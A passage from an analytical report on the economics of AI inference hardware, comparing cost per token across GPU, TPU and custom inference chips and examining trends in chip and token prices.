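All rows use 8-bit numbers except the gpt-oss row, which uses 4-bit. In the first row, the ratio passes 35 at about 85 tokens a second, so NVIDIA's figure is believable for a large mixture-of-experts model on a rack, at a speed that strains the older chip. Between 40 and 99 tokens a second, the H100's cost rises almost twelvefold and the GB300's less than fourfold. Most of the increase in the ratio therefore comes from the H100 nearing its limit, as the old server does in the invented example.

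The cost reduction is much smaller under other conditions. Llama 3.3 70B is a dense model, meaning that every token passes through every parameter, and at 70 gigabytes it is small enough to run without a rack. SemiAnalysis found that running it at 38 tokens a second was 2.4 times cheaper on the B200 than on the H100.

The gap grows when the newer chip uses fewer bits per number than the older one. Patel and colleagues measured the GB300's output per chip at up to 100 times the H100's when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers and the H100 used 8-bit numbers, and up to 65 times when both used 8-bit numbers.

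Part of the racks' lead may also come from the way cost is calculated. When a system has separate pools of chips for reading and writing, SemiAnalysis calculates its cost per reading chip or per writing chip rather than over all the chips. It warns that this makes comparisons with single-pool systems unfair.

Using the H100 as the baseline makes later chips look better. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed, about 40 percent more memory speed and 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, for 4 percent more per hour. Peak operations per dollar would therefore predict that its tokens cost slightly more. On Llama 3.3 70B, SemiAnalysis found the H200's tokens 2.0, 2.7 and 4.7 times cheaper at the three speeds in the table. The main reason is probably that the model's weights leave only about 10 gigabytes for users' records on an H100, compared with about 70 on an H200. On gpt-oss 120B, a mixture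 of experts that loads far less for each token, SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* shows the two chips within 10 percent of each other.

The B200's gain on Llama shrinks to between 1.5 and 1.7 times when measured against the H200. Its peak 8-bit speed and hourly cost predict a gain of about 1.6 times. An analyst who looked only at this comparison would have concluded that peak operations predict token costs very well.

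### Software gains on the same chip

A chip's cost per token keeps falling after the operator buys it. In the April 2025 round of the industry benchmark MLPerf, the three-year-old Hopper generation performed 60 percent better than a year earlier on some tests (AIwire, 2025). InferenceX shows changes over weeks.

| Chip and model | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, DeepSeek R1 | October 2025 to February 2026 | None | Patel and colleagues |
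| GB200 rack, DeepSeek R1 | Just over one month | 20% higher maximum output | Patel and colleagues |
| B200, DeepSeek R1 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Output doubled at some speeds | Patel and colleagues |
| AMD MI355X, DeepSeek R1 | December 2025 to January 2026 | Output up to doubled | Patel and colleagues |
| B200, gpt-oss 120B | Two months in 2025 | Cost down fivefold | NVIDIA |

The gains continued on newer models in the autumn of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* shows that serving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost 56 percent less on the B300 than in the 2 October result, and 40 percent less on AMD's MI355X than in the 12 October result.

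Much of the gain comes from using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one step, which needs little more memory traffic than generating a single token. Multi-token prediction builds the drafting into the large model. Patel and colleagues found that it cut the cost of DeepSeek R1 in one set-up from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, with no significant loss of accuracy. The gain is smaller for large batches, which leave less arithmetic capacity idle. NVIDIA's fivefold gain on gpt-oss relied on a new drafting model as well as other changes to the software on that chip.

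Other gains come from many small optimizations. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes how Google's engineers merged two exchanges of data between chips into one. This saved about 80 microseconds in each of the 58 mixture-of-experts layers of a DeepSeek model, or 4.6 milliseconds per step. That is about 23% of the 20 milliseconds a step takes at 50 tokens per second.

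The H200's performance stayed flat over time, which shows that these gains run out. Patel and colleagues say its software was close to the hardware's limit for this workload from the start. The utilization figures from ralphmao also imply that software using every available operation would process input tokens at most about three times as fast as DeepSeek's, and generate output tokens at most about seven times as fast, unless it also did less work per token.

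New chips often launch with poor software, which distorts comparisons between generations. Blackwell Ultra is specified to run as fast as Blackwell at 8 bits and 1.5 times as fast at 4 bits. Patel and colleagues instead measured up to 1.5 times the speed at 8 bits and only 1.1 times at 4, and they suspect that the newer chip's software was not ready. The older chip has usually had years of tuning, so a launch-day test tends to understate the eventual gain. Extrapolating from a new chip's first year of improvement would overstate that gain, much as extrapolating from the first years of mining ASICs did.

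### A cheap chip with expensive tokens

Google's TPU v6e has the best peak performance per dollar in Epoch AI's data, 5.9 times the H100's. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested it on rented hardware with Llama 3.3 70B, at 30 tokens a second per user. Diakov, who reported the results for the website Aigazine, gives costs per million tokens of $5.13 for the TPU, $2.24 for AMD's MI300X and $1.06 for the H100. Based on peak performance per dollar, the TPU should have cost almost six times less per token than the H100, but it cost almost five times more, a discrepancy of a factor of about 28.

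The rental price accounts for a factor of a little under six of that. Epoch AI's price for the TPU is Google's own purchase cost, while a customer pays Google $2.70 an hour. In Trelis' *TPU vs GPU*, a smaller test, an H100 rented for $2.99 an hour. The TPU has 0.93 times the H100's peak performance, so at these rents the two chips offer almost the same peak performance per dollar, and the sixfold advantage disappears even before token output is compared.

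The remaining factor of about five comes from the difference in tokens per second. A TPU v6e has about half the H100's memory speed and 32 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, so it can generate tokens much more slowly even with equal computing power. The software was also immature. Diakov notes that limited support in vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, restricted the TPU to a single model in the tests. Ibarra and colleagues explain that vLLM, which is built on the PyTorch framework, reached TPUs through a layer that translated the model into Google's own framework, which caused many problems. Google's internal services don't depend on that layer, so outside renters got worse performance from the chip than Google's own engineers did.

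Trelis' test points in the same direction, at $2.85 per million tokens for eight TPUs and $0.57 for one H200, but it is weaker evidence because it sent only eight requests at a time to each. The eight TPUs were only slightly faster per request and cost 5.4 times as much per hour, so most of the fivefold gap comes from renting eight chips to do a job that one could do. The result might have been quite different at 64 requests. In an earlier comparison, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the advantage depended on load, with AMD's MI300X having the lower cost per token at high loads and NVIDIA's chips being faster at low ones.

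The next TPU did much better. Ibarra and colleagues tested the TPU v7 on Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, using new software that runs PyTorch directly. At 100 tokens a second per user and 8-bit precision, it cost $0.181 per million tokens, compared with $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300. At 20 tokens a second, it delivered 50 percent more tokens per dollar than the B200 at the cost to an outside buyer, and 77 percent more at Google's own cost of $1.03 an hour.

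These results come from 8-bit tests without separate reading and writing pools. The v7 doesn't support 4-bit arithmetic, and NVIDIA's chips keep the lead when they use 4-bit. At medium response times, the TPU was about 30 percent behind a GB300 rack with separate pools.

The same chips can rank differently on performance per dollar depending on whether customers buy or rent them. In a May 2025 comparison, SemiAnalysis found that either NVIDIA's H200 or AMD's MI325X could give buyers more performance per dollar, depending on the workload, but that NVIDIA was always better for customers renting for less than six months.

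### What a forecaster must hold fixed

A trend depends more on the choice of conditions than on the choice of curve. Epoch AI's data show large H100 sales in early 2023 and the first GB300 sales in the second quarter of 2025, about two and a quarter years apart. The table gives several measures of the gain from the H100 to the GB300 as yearly rates.

| Measure of the gain from H100 to GB300 | Gain | Implied yearly fall in cost |
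|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per dollar of hourly cost | 1.3× | 11% |
| Epoch AI's peak performance per dollar of purchase price | 2.33× | 31% |
| DeepSeek R1 at 40 tokens a second per user | 15× | 70% |
| DeepSeek R1 at 99 tokens a second per user | 49× | 82% |

A series of costs per token should therefore keep the same model, precision, request length and speed per user. The oldest chip should reach that speed comfortably, because near its maximum speed the gain from newer chips can take almost any value. About half the maximum is a reasonable choice, and in the invented example it gave a gain of 3 for a doubling of memory speed. Forecasts for services that need fast answers should use a second series at a higher speed, starting from the first chip that can reach it.

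Costs per token can be compared across chip generations only if they all apply to the same kind of payer (owner or renter) and all count the same tokens (either all tokens or only output tokens).

Running every chip with today's software isolates the effect of the hardware, which is what a curve through chip generations needs. But it doesn't show what operators paid in the past, because an H100 in 2023 ran worse software than the one in the table. A forecast of operators' costs needs a separate term for software gains, and that term should shrink as a chip ages. For chips too new to have benchmarks, performance has to be estimated from their specifications. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, has begun to build such an estimate for Epoch AI that counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic.

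Rubin will be the next test of these rules. Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA* reports the company's claim that a Rubin rack's cost per token is up to 35 times lower than a GB300 rack's, on recorded coding sessions with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At SemiAnalysis' hourly costs, a 35-fold reduction would require about 55 times as many tokens per chip. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* shows the GB300's cost on this model ranging 20-fold across three speeds, from $0.009 to $0.179 per million tokens. Rubin's gain could be 35-fold at the most expensive speed and far smaller at the cheapest, so a forecaster needs Rubin's cost at the speed chosen for the series, not the largest ratio on the chart.

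## Chips designed only for inference

Rubin, like earlier NVIDIA generations, can train models as well as run them. Training takes a great deal of arithmetic, so a chip that only runs models can have less arithmetic capacity. Most designers of such chips have made this trade to move data out of memory faster, since memory limits how fast a chip generates output.

### Memory on the chip

A GPU keeps the model in stacks of memory beside the processor. Chips from the startup Groq keep it in SRAM, which is memory built into the processor. SRAM is much faster but takes up far more silicon per byte, so each chip holds very little. The third-generation Groq chip has 500 megabytes, compared with 288 gigabytes for a GB300. DeepSeek R1's 671 gigabytes of parameters fit on three GB300s but would need more than 1,300 Groq chips, or over five full racks, not counting the memory needed for users' conversations.

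Groq's system has so little room for users' records that batches stay small and the cost of the racks is spread over few tokens. SemiAnalysis judged in March 2026 that the system was not economical for serving tokens at scale on its own, although its speed can command a high price.

In December 2025 NVIDIA paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire most of its staff. It now pairs Groq chips with GPUs. The GPUs hold the users' records and do the calculations that need them, while the Groq chips run the expert blocks, which need only the model's parameters. Groq's chips have little production history. The second generation never shipped because the links between chips were slower than advertised. In August 2026 NVIDIA announced that the third generation was in full production and that Nebius was the first AI cloud to adopt it. NVIDIA projects up to 35 times more tokens per megawatt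 on trillion-parameter models.

Groq chips avoid two shortages. They need no high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Samsung makes them on a 4 nm process rather than on TSMC's crowded 3 nm lines. NVIDIA can therefore sell them without making fewer GPUs.

Factories usually print dozens of chips on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut them apart. Cerebras keeps the wafer whole as a single chip with 44 gigabytes of SRAM. Its weak point is the connection between wafers, which carries only 150 gigabytes a second. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, estimated that the parts for one system cost $450,000, up from $350,000 before memory prices rose. The wafer itself costs about $20,000. Much of the rest goes on custom power and cooling equipment, so a cheaper or better wafer would do little to reduce the total.

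The CS-4, which Cerebras announced in August 2026, runs the same 5 nm wafer at twice the clock speed. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, expect it to generate almost 4,000 tokens a second per user on leading models, compared with about 100 for a Blackwell GPU under realistic load. They think each wafer will cost about as much as before. Power consumption has roughly doubled, so output per watt has hardly improved. They also estimate that serving DeepSeek V4 Pro to 256 users at once, with a million-token context, would take about 40 Cerebras systems and over $20 million of hardware.

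Buyers want the speed anyway. OpenAI has ordered 750 megawatts of capacity from Cerebras, which Cerebras has until 2028 to supply, and Futurum Group's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip by Doubling Power* (2026) puts Cerebras's total order backlog at $25.4 billion.

### Separate chips for reading and writing

Reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic but doesn't need fast memory, so a chip that only reads prompts can use cheaper memory. NVIDIA announced one, the Rubin CPX. According to SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*, it replaces HBM with graphics memory that costs less than half as much per gigabyte, and has about a tenth of the standard Rubin's memory speed. In March 2026 NVIDIA presented the Groq rack, which speeds up writing the response. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) concluded that the plan for a prompt-reading rack had turned into the Groq rack.

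An operator who buys separate chips for reading and writing also fixes the ratio between them at purchase. Suppose a fleet has 50 reading chips and 50 writing chips, which suits its traffic. If the same number of requests later needs 30 reading chips and 70 writing chips, the fleet can handle only 71 percent of the requests, and more than half of the reading chips stand idle. Xie and colleagues point out that reasoning models caused such a shift by raising the cost of writing, and that coding agents, which reuse text the system has already processed, then lowered the cost of reading.

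### Chips that large buyers design for themselves

Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium can also train models, so they are specialized for AI but not for inference alone. Much of their saving comes from avoiding the chip seller's margin. Google has since added an inference chip, the TPU 8i. Activant Capital's *Speed was a niche, now it's strategic* (2026), an investor's opinion piece, describes a system of 1,152 of these chips with 331.8 terabytes of shared memory. A trillion-parameter model would take up 0.3 percent of that, leaving the rest for users' records. This allows very large batches and cheap tokens, whereas Groq's design favours speed.

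TPUs and Trainium do their arithmetic on large grids of multipliers, and a calculation that doesn't fit the grid leaves part of it idle. On a hypothetical grid 256 columns wide, a matrix of 300 columns takes two passes and uses 59 percent of their capacity. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) describes this as a weakness that OpenAI's chip avoids by handling smaller shapes.

OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom developed the Jalapeño chip from scratch for running language models. It can perform about 870 operations at 4 bits for each byte it can load from memory, roughly half as many as Rubin, and that balance suits writing. OpenAI decided against separate chips for reading and writing because the mix of work changes over time and a single pool of chips can handle any of it.

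OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gives tokens per kilowatt of rated chip power. Combining these figures with the chips' power ratings and SemiAnalysis's hourly costs ($1.47 for Jalapeño) gives a rough cost per token at each chip's maximum output.

| Model | NVIDIA chip | Jalapeño's gain per watt | Cost per million tokens, Jalapeño | Cost per million tokens, NVIDIA | NVIDIA ÷ Jalapeño |
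|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | GB200 | 1.9× | $0.007 | $0.010 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7× | $0.030 | $0.039 | 1.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5× | $0.032 | $0.039 | 1.2 |

The saving per dollar is smaller than the saving per watt because a Jalapeño costs more per hour for each watt it draws. OpenAI also reports gains of 54 to 104 times per watt, measured at the highest speed per user that the NVIDIA chip reached. These ratios are so high mostly because the NVIDIA chip is older and was running at the limit of its range, as with the H100 earlier.

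Rubin is a fairer comparison for Jalapeño, since both chips use HBM4. Shan and colleagues found that the two produced about the same number of output tokens per dollar, but only Rubin was using speculative decoding, which they expect to make tokens three to five times cheaper. OpenAI supplied all the numbers, though Shan and colleagues watched the runs in its lab. The tests covered only single requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which are easier to tune for than the long sessions of coding agents.

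OpenAI said in August that it would begin deploying its Jalapeño chip by the end of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that only a limited number of systems would be in place by then, and Shan and colleagues expect most production in late 2027. The chip is for OpenAI's own use, according to Roach's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* (2026).

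### Chips for one kind of model, or for one model

The startup Etched designs chips only for transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Leaving out circuits for other work makes room for more multipliers, but the chip is of little use to its buyer if AI developers move to another architecture. It may not suit every transformer either, since Shan and colleagues include Etched among the designs with very large grids of multipliers.

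The startup Taalas has pursued an even narrower design, which builds one model's parameters into the circuit. The chip never has to load them from memory, which removes a main limit on how fast it can generate text, although it still needs memory for users' conversations. A new model needs a new chip, so each chip is useful only as long as customers want that exact model.

Independent cost data are scarce for most of these designs. SemiAnalysis's July 2026 list of hourly costs has 13 entries, including the TPU v7 and Jalapeño, but nothing from Amazon, Groq, Cerebras, Etched or Taalas.

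### When a custom chip pays for itself

A company that designs its own chip pays a large sum before it makes the first one. The sum covers engineers, design software, licences for ready-made circuit blocks and the masks, which are the stencils that factories use to print circuits. The chip pays for itself when

saving per unit of work × lifetime work > design and mask cost

In *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing*, Xie, Davidson and colleagues summarize a series of studies of "ASIC Clouds", data centres full of chips made for one task. Under their proposed two-for-two rule, a custom chip is likely to save money if it at least halves the cost of the work and the existing computing bill is at least twice the chip's design and mask cost. For example, halving a $20 million bill would recover a $10 million development cost.

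Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues (2017) worked out in *Moonwalk* how the choice of process node changes this calculation. A set of masks cost about $1.25 million at 40 nm and $5.7 million at 16 nm. They compared a deep-learning chip at three nodes with NVIDIA's K20X, a GPU of the time. The last column below is calculated from their figures, and its 40 nm value matches the $326 million threshold they give.

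| Option | Design and mask cost | Cost to own and run, per trillion operations a second | Cheapest when the GPU bill would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | none | $17,580 | under $3.3 million |
| 40 nm chip | $3.3 million | $100 | $3.3 million to $326 million |
| 28 nm chip | $4.3 million | $44 | $326 million to $2.9 billion |
| 16 nm chip | $8.6 million | $18 | over $2.9 billion |

A service that needs 1,000 trillion operations a second would cost $17.6 million on GPUs. On the 40 nm chip it would cost $0.1 million plus $3.3 million for design and masks, saving about $14 million. The two options cost the same at about 186 trillion operations a second, the equivalent of about 720 of these GPUs. Moving to 16 nm would add $5.4 million in fixed costs to save about $80,000, so Khazraee and colleagues recommended older nodes for most custom chips. Groq's first chip also used an older node, 14 nm,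 when rivals were mostly on 7 nm.

Inference-only chips no longer have a 175-fold advantage over GPUs. That figure compared a chip that existed only on paper with the K20X, a GPU that had no circuits made for neural networks. Google's first TPU, which was actually built, did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a server with NVIDIA's K80. By 2018, training an image-recognition model on rented TPUs cost about half as much as on rented V100s, NVIDIA's first GPUs with tensor cores. Energy and rental price are different measures, but GPUs had clearly adopted much of the TPU's specialized design.

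The smaller a custom chip's cost advantage, the larger the GPU bill it must replace to recover its fixed cost. If the chip is g times cheaper per unit of work, the break-even GPU bill is the fixed cost times g ÷ (g − 1). A chip that is ten times cheaper needs a bill only 1.1 times its fixed cost, while one that is 1.3 times cheaper needs 4.3 times. Suppose a modern design programme costs $1 billion (an invented figure). At 1.3 times cheaper, which is about Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell in the table above, the chip breaks even if the company would otherwise have spent $4.3 billion on GPUs. At SemiAnalysis's rate for the GB300, that pays for about 43,000 GPUs over five years. OpenAI and Broadcom plan data centres on the scale of gigawatts, and one gigawatt can power several hundred thousand GPUs. The largest AI companies therefore need enough chips to justify a custom design, but few others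 do.

### The risk that models change first

The formula assumes the chip stays useful for its whole planned life. Suppose a company plans to use a chip for five years, and each year of use saves half of the fixed cost, so the chip breaks even after two years. Each year there is some chance that a new model architecture makes the chip useless from then on.

| Yearly chance of obsolescence | Expected years of use | Expected savings ÷ fixed cost |
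|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 40% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.97 |

A flexible chip probably belongs near the top of the table, because it can run older models or run new ones less efficiently. A chip with one model built in belongs near or below the bottom, since AI developers replace their models every year or so. Such a chip would have to save much more per token, or cost much less to design, to make up for its shorter useful life.

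Long development times increase the risk. Design work on Jalapeño began in mid-2024, and most of the chips are due more than three years later. Since then, AI companies have moved to reasoning models and then to agents, and each changed the balance between reading and writing. OpenAI reports that AI-written software got three open-weight models outside the original plan running well on the chip within two months. If that holds up, new model structures will become a smaller risk for any reprogrammable chip.

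Rival chips also improve during those three years. If the cost per token on GPUs falls 30 percent a year, it drops to about a third in three years. A chip planned to cost a third as much per token as today's GPU would then roughly match the GPU on sale at its launch. Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell and near-tie with Rubin seem to fit this pattern.

### A lower level or a steeper slope?

Suppose the cost of a million tokens has fallen 30 percent a year and is now $1.00. Next year a new type of chip brings it to $0.35, half of the $0.70 that the trend predicted. The forecaster can treat the extra fall in three ways:

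- **Continuation:** the new chip is one of the uneven steps that make up the old trend, so costs return to the old line.
- **Drop in level:** costs stay at half of the old line and keep falling 30 percent a year.
- **Steeper slope:** costs keep falling as fast as they did in the year of the new chip, by 65 percent a year.

| Year | Continuation | Drop in level | Steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.70 | $0.35 | $0.35 |
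| 2 | $0.49 | $0.25 | $0.12 |
| 3 | $0.34 | $0.17 | $0.043 |
| 5 | $0.17 | $0.084 | $0.005 |

After five years, the drop in level still leaves the cost at half the old trend, while the steeper slope leaves it at 1/32 of the old trend. The forecast from the random walk with drift falls between the last two columns because it keeps the whole drop and also averages the unusual year into the drift. If the cost fell 30 percent in each of the five earlier years, this model forecasts falls of 38 percent a year and a cost of $0.053 in year 5.

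There is little evidence that specialized AI chips improve faster than GPUs. Google's TPUs have the longest history, and Epoch AI estimates that their computing power per dollar grew about 26 percent a year between the v4 and the v7, which is no faster than that of GPUs. Other designs provide less evidence. Amazon is on its third Trainium, but without a price for that chip its performance per dollar is unknown. Groq's second generation failed, and OpenAI is only now starting to deploy its first chip. Cerebras is on its third wafer and fourth system, and it aims to double its speed every year. However, it achieved the latest doubling by running the same wafer at higher power, which gets harder each time. In cryptocurrency mining, too, the move to ASICs brought a one-time gain.

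For an industry-wide forecast, continuing the past trend is the best default. That trend already includes tensor cores, lower precision and rack-scale links, each of which was new once, so adding a separate drop for every new design would count some of that progress twice. For a single company that replaces bought GPUs with its own chips, a one-time drop in cost makes more sense, in proportion to the share of tokens that move. If the new chip halves the cost per token and serves 30 percent of the tokens, the average cost falls by 15 percent. While that share is growing, the company's costs fall faster than the trend, and a forecaster could mistake this for a lasting change in the rate of decline. Several generations that each improve faster than GPUs would be good evidence of a lasting change.

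Very fast tokens need a separate cost series. There is no Blackwell GPU cost for comparison at 2,000 tokens a second per user, so there is no earlier trend for new chips to continue or fall below. Cerebras has only two generations of chips at such speeds, which gives only one change for estimating a trend. If the noise is like that of transistors, the random-walk formula gives a one-standard-deviation error of a factor of about 2.9 four years ahead.

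## What buyers pay per token and per task

A cheaper chip makes tokens cheaper for customers only if the companies in between pass the saving on. The chip maker sells to a cloud company, the cloud company rents the chip out by the hour, and a model provider uses it to sell tokens. Each company adds a margin, the share of its selling price that remains after its costs:

price = cost ÷ (1 − margin)

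Suppose chips cost $0.10 to make for every million tokens they process. The numbers here are invented and ignore all costs except chips. With a 75 percent margin, the chip maker charges $0.40. A cloud company with a 30 percent margin then charges $0.57, and a model provider with a 50 percent margin charges $1.14. If the provider's margin shrinks to 20 percent, the price drops by more than a third, to $0.71, even though the chips are the same. The provider loses money if it charges less than $0.57.

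In a post that preceded their paper *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT point out that price cuts from competition stop once prices reach the competitive level, whereas technical progress can continue. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much of a past price decline came from shrinking margins.

### Rents rose while token prices fell

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rental prices rose in 2026 while token prices fell sharply, and attributes the drop to cheap open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. The effective price that firms pay per token fell 41 percent between March and early September, according to data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). No single index covers all activity,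 but the public indexes from Silicon Data and Ramp were both falling in October (Phillips, 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*).

Phillips concludes that AI companies' costs exceed what they can charge, by a growing amount. The two price series alone can't show that, because a GPU-hour also yields more tokens than it used to. If rents had risen 20 percent (an invented figure) while token prices fell 41 percent, a provider would have needed 1.2 ÷ 0.59, or about twice as many tokens per hour, to keep its margin. Doubling output in half a year is a lot, but SemiAnalysis measured a software gain of about that size on one chip in the autumn. Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, an investor's essay, points out that every layer of the industry beneath the falling prices had record revenue in 2026. Revenue can grow while margins shrink, so this doesn't settle whether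 Phillips is right either.

Individual price cuts provide better evidence about margins. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the main ones. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, on 26 June 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. On 30 July it cut both prices by 80 percent. Chips do not improve that much in five weeks. If OpenAI's costs stayed the same and the new price covers them, at least 80 percent of the old price was margin. But better software may have lowered its costs, or OpenAI may now be selling at a loss. Woolf notes that at the old price Luna would have compared badly with DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, which suggests a competitive motive.

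The larger GPT-5.6 Sol came out at $5 and $30, the same as its predecessor, so price competition was much stronger for small models than for the best ones.

List prices also don't reflect what subscribers pay. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) gives an estimate that the usage allowed by a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost up to $14,000 at list prices. A subscriber who used that much would pay about one seventieth of the list price per token, but most subscribers presumably use far less.

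### Du's price tiers

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) collects 62 list prices from June 2020 (GPT-3) to early 2026, sorts them into three tiers by input price, and fits a constant yearly rate of decline to each tier. The half-life in the table is the time a price takes to halve.

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Records | Half-life | Yearly fall | Variation that the date explains |
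|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 23 | 1.10 years | 47% | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 25 | 1.55 years | 36% | 31% |
| Flagship | over $5 | 12 | 3.59 years | 18% | 3% |

The fits are loose, with the date explaining less than a third of the variation in prices even in the mid tier, and almost none for flagships.

Sorting models by price also distorts the trends. If a flagship's successor costs less than $5, it falls outside the flagship tier, and that tier's trend misses the price drop. Du also applies the rule inconsistently. The mid tier's fitted line starts at about $61, and Du's example of a mid-tier series starts with GPT-4 at $30, which Du also lists as a flagship. Including expensive early models in the mid tier makes its price decline steeper.

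The finding that flagship prices show almost no trend is still plausible, because companies tend to launch a new flagship at about the price of the old one. Du adds that models trained to reason at length sold for 31.5 times the price of other models on average. The ratio fell from 83 in the third quarter of 2024 to 0.5 in the first quarter of 2025, when DeepSeek offered R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens against $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du infers that the premium reflected market power, since no firm could profitably sell at $0.55 if reasoning tokens were inherently expensive to produce. DeepSeek's price shows that a reasoning model can be cheap, but OpenAI has not published o1's size, so o1 may have cost more to run.

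### The break in May 2024

Du also finds that the trend changed in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 and DeepSeek released V2 at $0.14. GPT-4o mini followed in July at $0.15. Du thinks competition then replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices.

The reported p-value of 0.005 overstates the statistical evidence for the break. Du tested every candidate date and kept the one with the largest test statistic, 5.74, but that p-value would be right only for a date chosen in advance. After a search over dates, the usual threshold for significance at the 5 percent level is about 5.9, so the break just misses it. The test also can't identify a cause, and DeepSeek-V2 was both a new competitor and a more efficient model. Gundlach and colleagues noticed a similar bend in their price data around May 2024 and suspected that cheap open models had pushed down the prices of later closed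 ones.

The market became less concentrated. Du estimates that OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent in the three years to early 2026, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 percent in 18 months. Du had no sales volumes, so these estimates are indirect.

### Did hardware contribute nothing?

Du finds that GPU hardware contributed −0.9 percent of the fall in token costs, while a residual, which Du attributes to software and model design, contributed 103.7 percent. If this were right, past trends in chips would be useless for forecasting token prices.

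A residual is the part of a change in cost that the measured inputs don't explain, so it depends on how the analyst measures hardware. In an invented example, the cost of a million tokens falls from $1.00 to $0.10. Part of the fall comes from a new chip that costs 1.4 times as much as the old one and produces 2.5 times as many tokens. The rest comes from better software and smaller models.

| How the analyst measures hardware | Hardware factor | Hardware's share of the fall | Residual |
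|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per dollar of chip | 2.5 ÷ 1.4 = 1.79 | 25% | 75% |
| Chip price only | 1 ÷ 1.4 = 0.71 | −15% | 115% |

The shares are in logs, so factors that multiply become shares that add up. Looking only at chip prices turns a real hardware gain into a small negative number and moves the gain into the residual. Du states the −0.9 percent without a GPU price series or a calculation, so nobody can check whether this happened, but such a mistake would tend to produce a result slightly below zero.

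Other evidence contradicts Du's figure. In SemiAnalysis' measurements, DeepSeek R1's tokens cost at most a fifteenth as much on a GB300 rack as on the H100. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, the kind of work coding agents do, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The average unit of computing power therefore delivered about 1.8 times as much inference as a year earlier.

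### The price of reaching a given score

Du's tiers don't account for how good the models are. Epoch AI's 2025 study measured how the price of models that reach a given score changed over time. For each test, Epoch took a score that a record-setting model had reached, went through later models in order of release, and kept each one that matched the score at a lower price than any before it. It then fitted a line to the logarithms of those prices. The table shows the series for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Prices are per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token.

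| Date | Cheapest model so far at GPT-4's level | Price |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year. The random walk with drift, which uses only the first and last prices, gives a fall of about 27-fold a year. Neither rate shows that nearly all of the fall happened in the first 14 months.

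Across six tests and many scores, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The 900-fold rate is for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. That price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, or about 60-fold, across four models over seven months, and the annual rate assumes that this pace would have lasted a full year. The slowest declines, for GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on MMLU and on the coding test HumanEval, were measured over 18 to 19 months.

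Epoch AI's 2025 study left out reasoning models because they write many more tokens per question, so comparing token prices would make them look cheaper than they are. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes that study as less than ideal evidence, because of this omission and because models may have trained on the test questions. It puts the price decline at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

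### Counting tokens as well as prices

*The Price of Progress* reaches a similar rate with a different method. The MIT team priced whole tests instead of single tokens, at the lowest rate any provider charged, so a reasoning model that writes ten times as many tokens counts as ten times as expensive. The token counts came from Epoch AI and the historical prices from archived web pages, for April 2024 to November 2025. The team then fitted

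log(price of running the test) = constant + b × score + c × time

with the score on a logit scale, which stretches the differences near 0 and 100 percent. The coefficient c says how fast the price changes at a given score, and e^(−c) is the yearly reduction factor.

The main results exclude any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. The brackets show 90 percent intervals.

| Test | All models | Open-weight models | All models, no filter | Open-weight, no filter |
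|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.8 | 1.2 |
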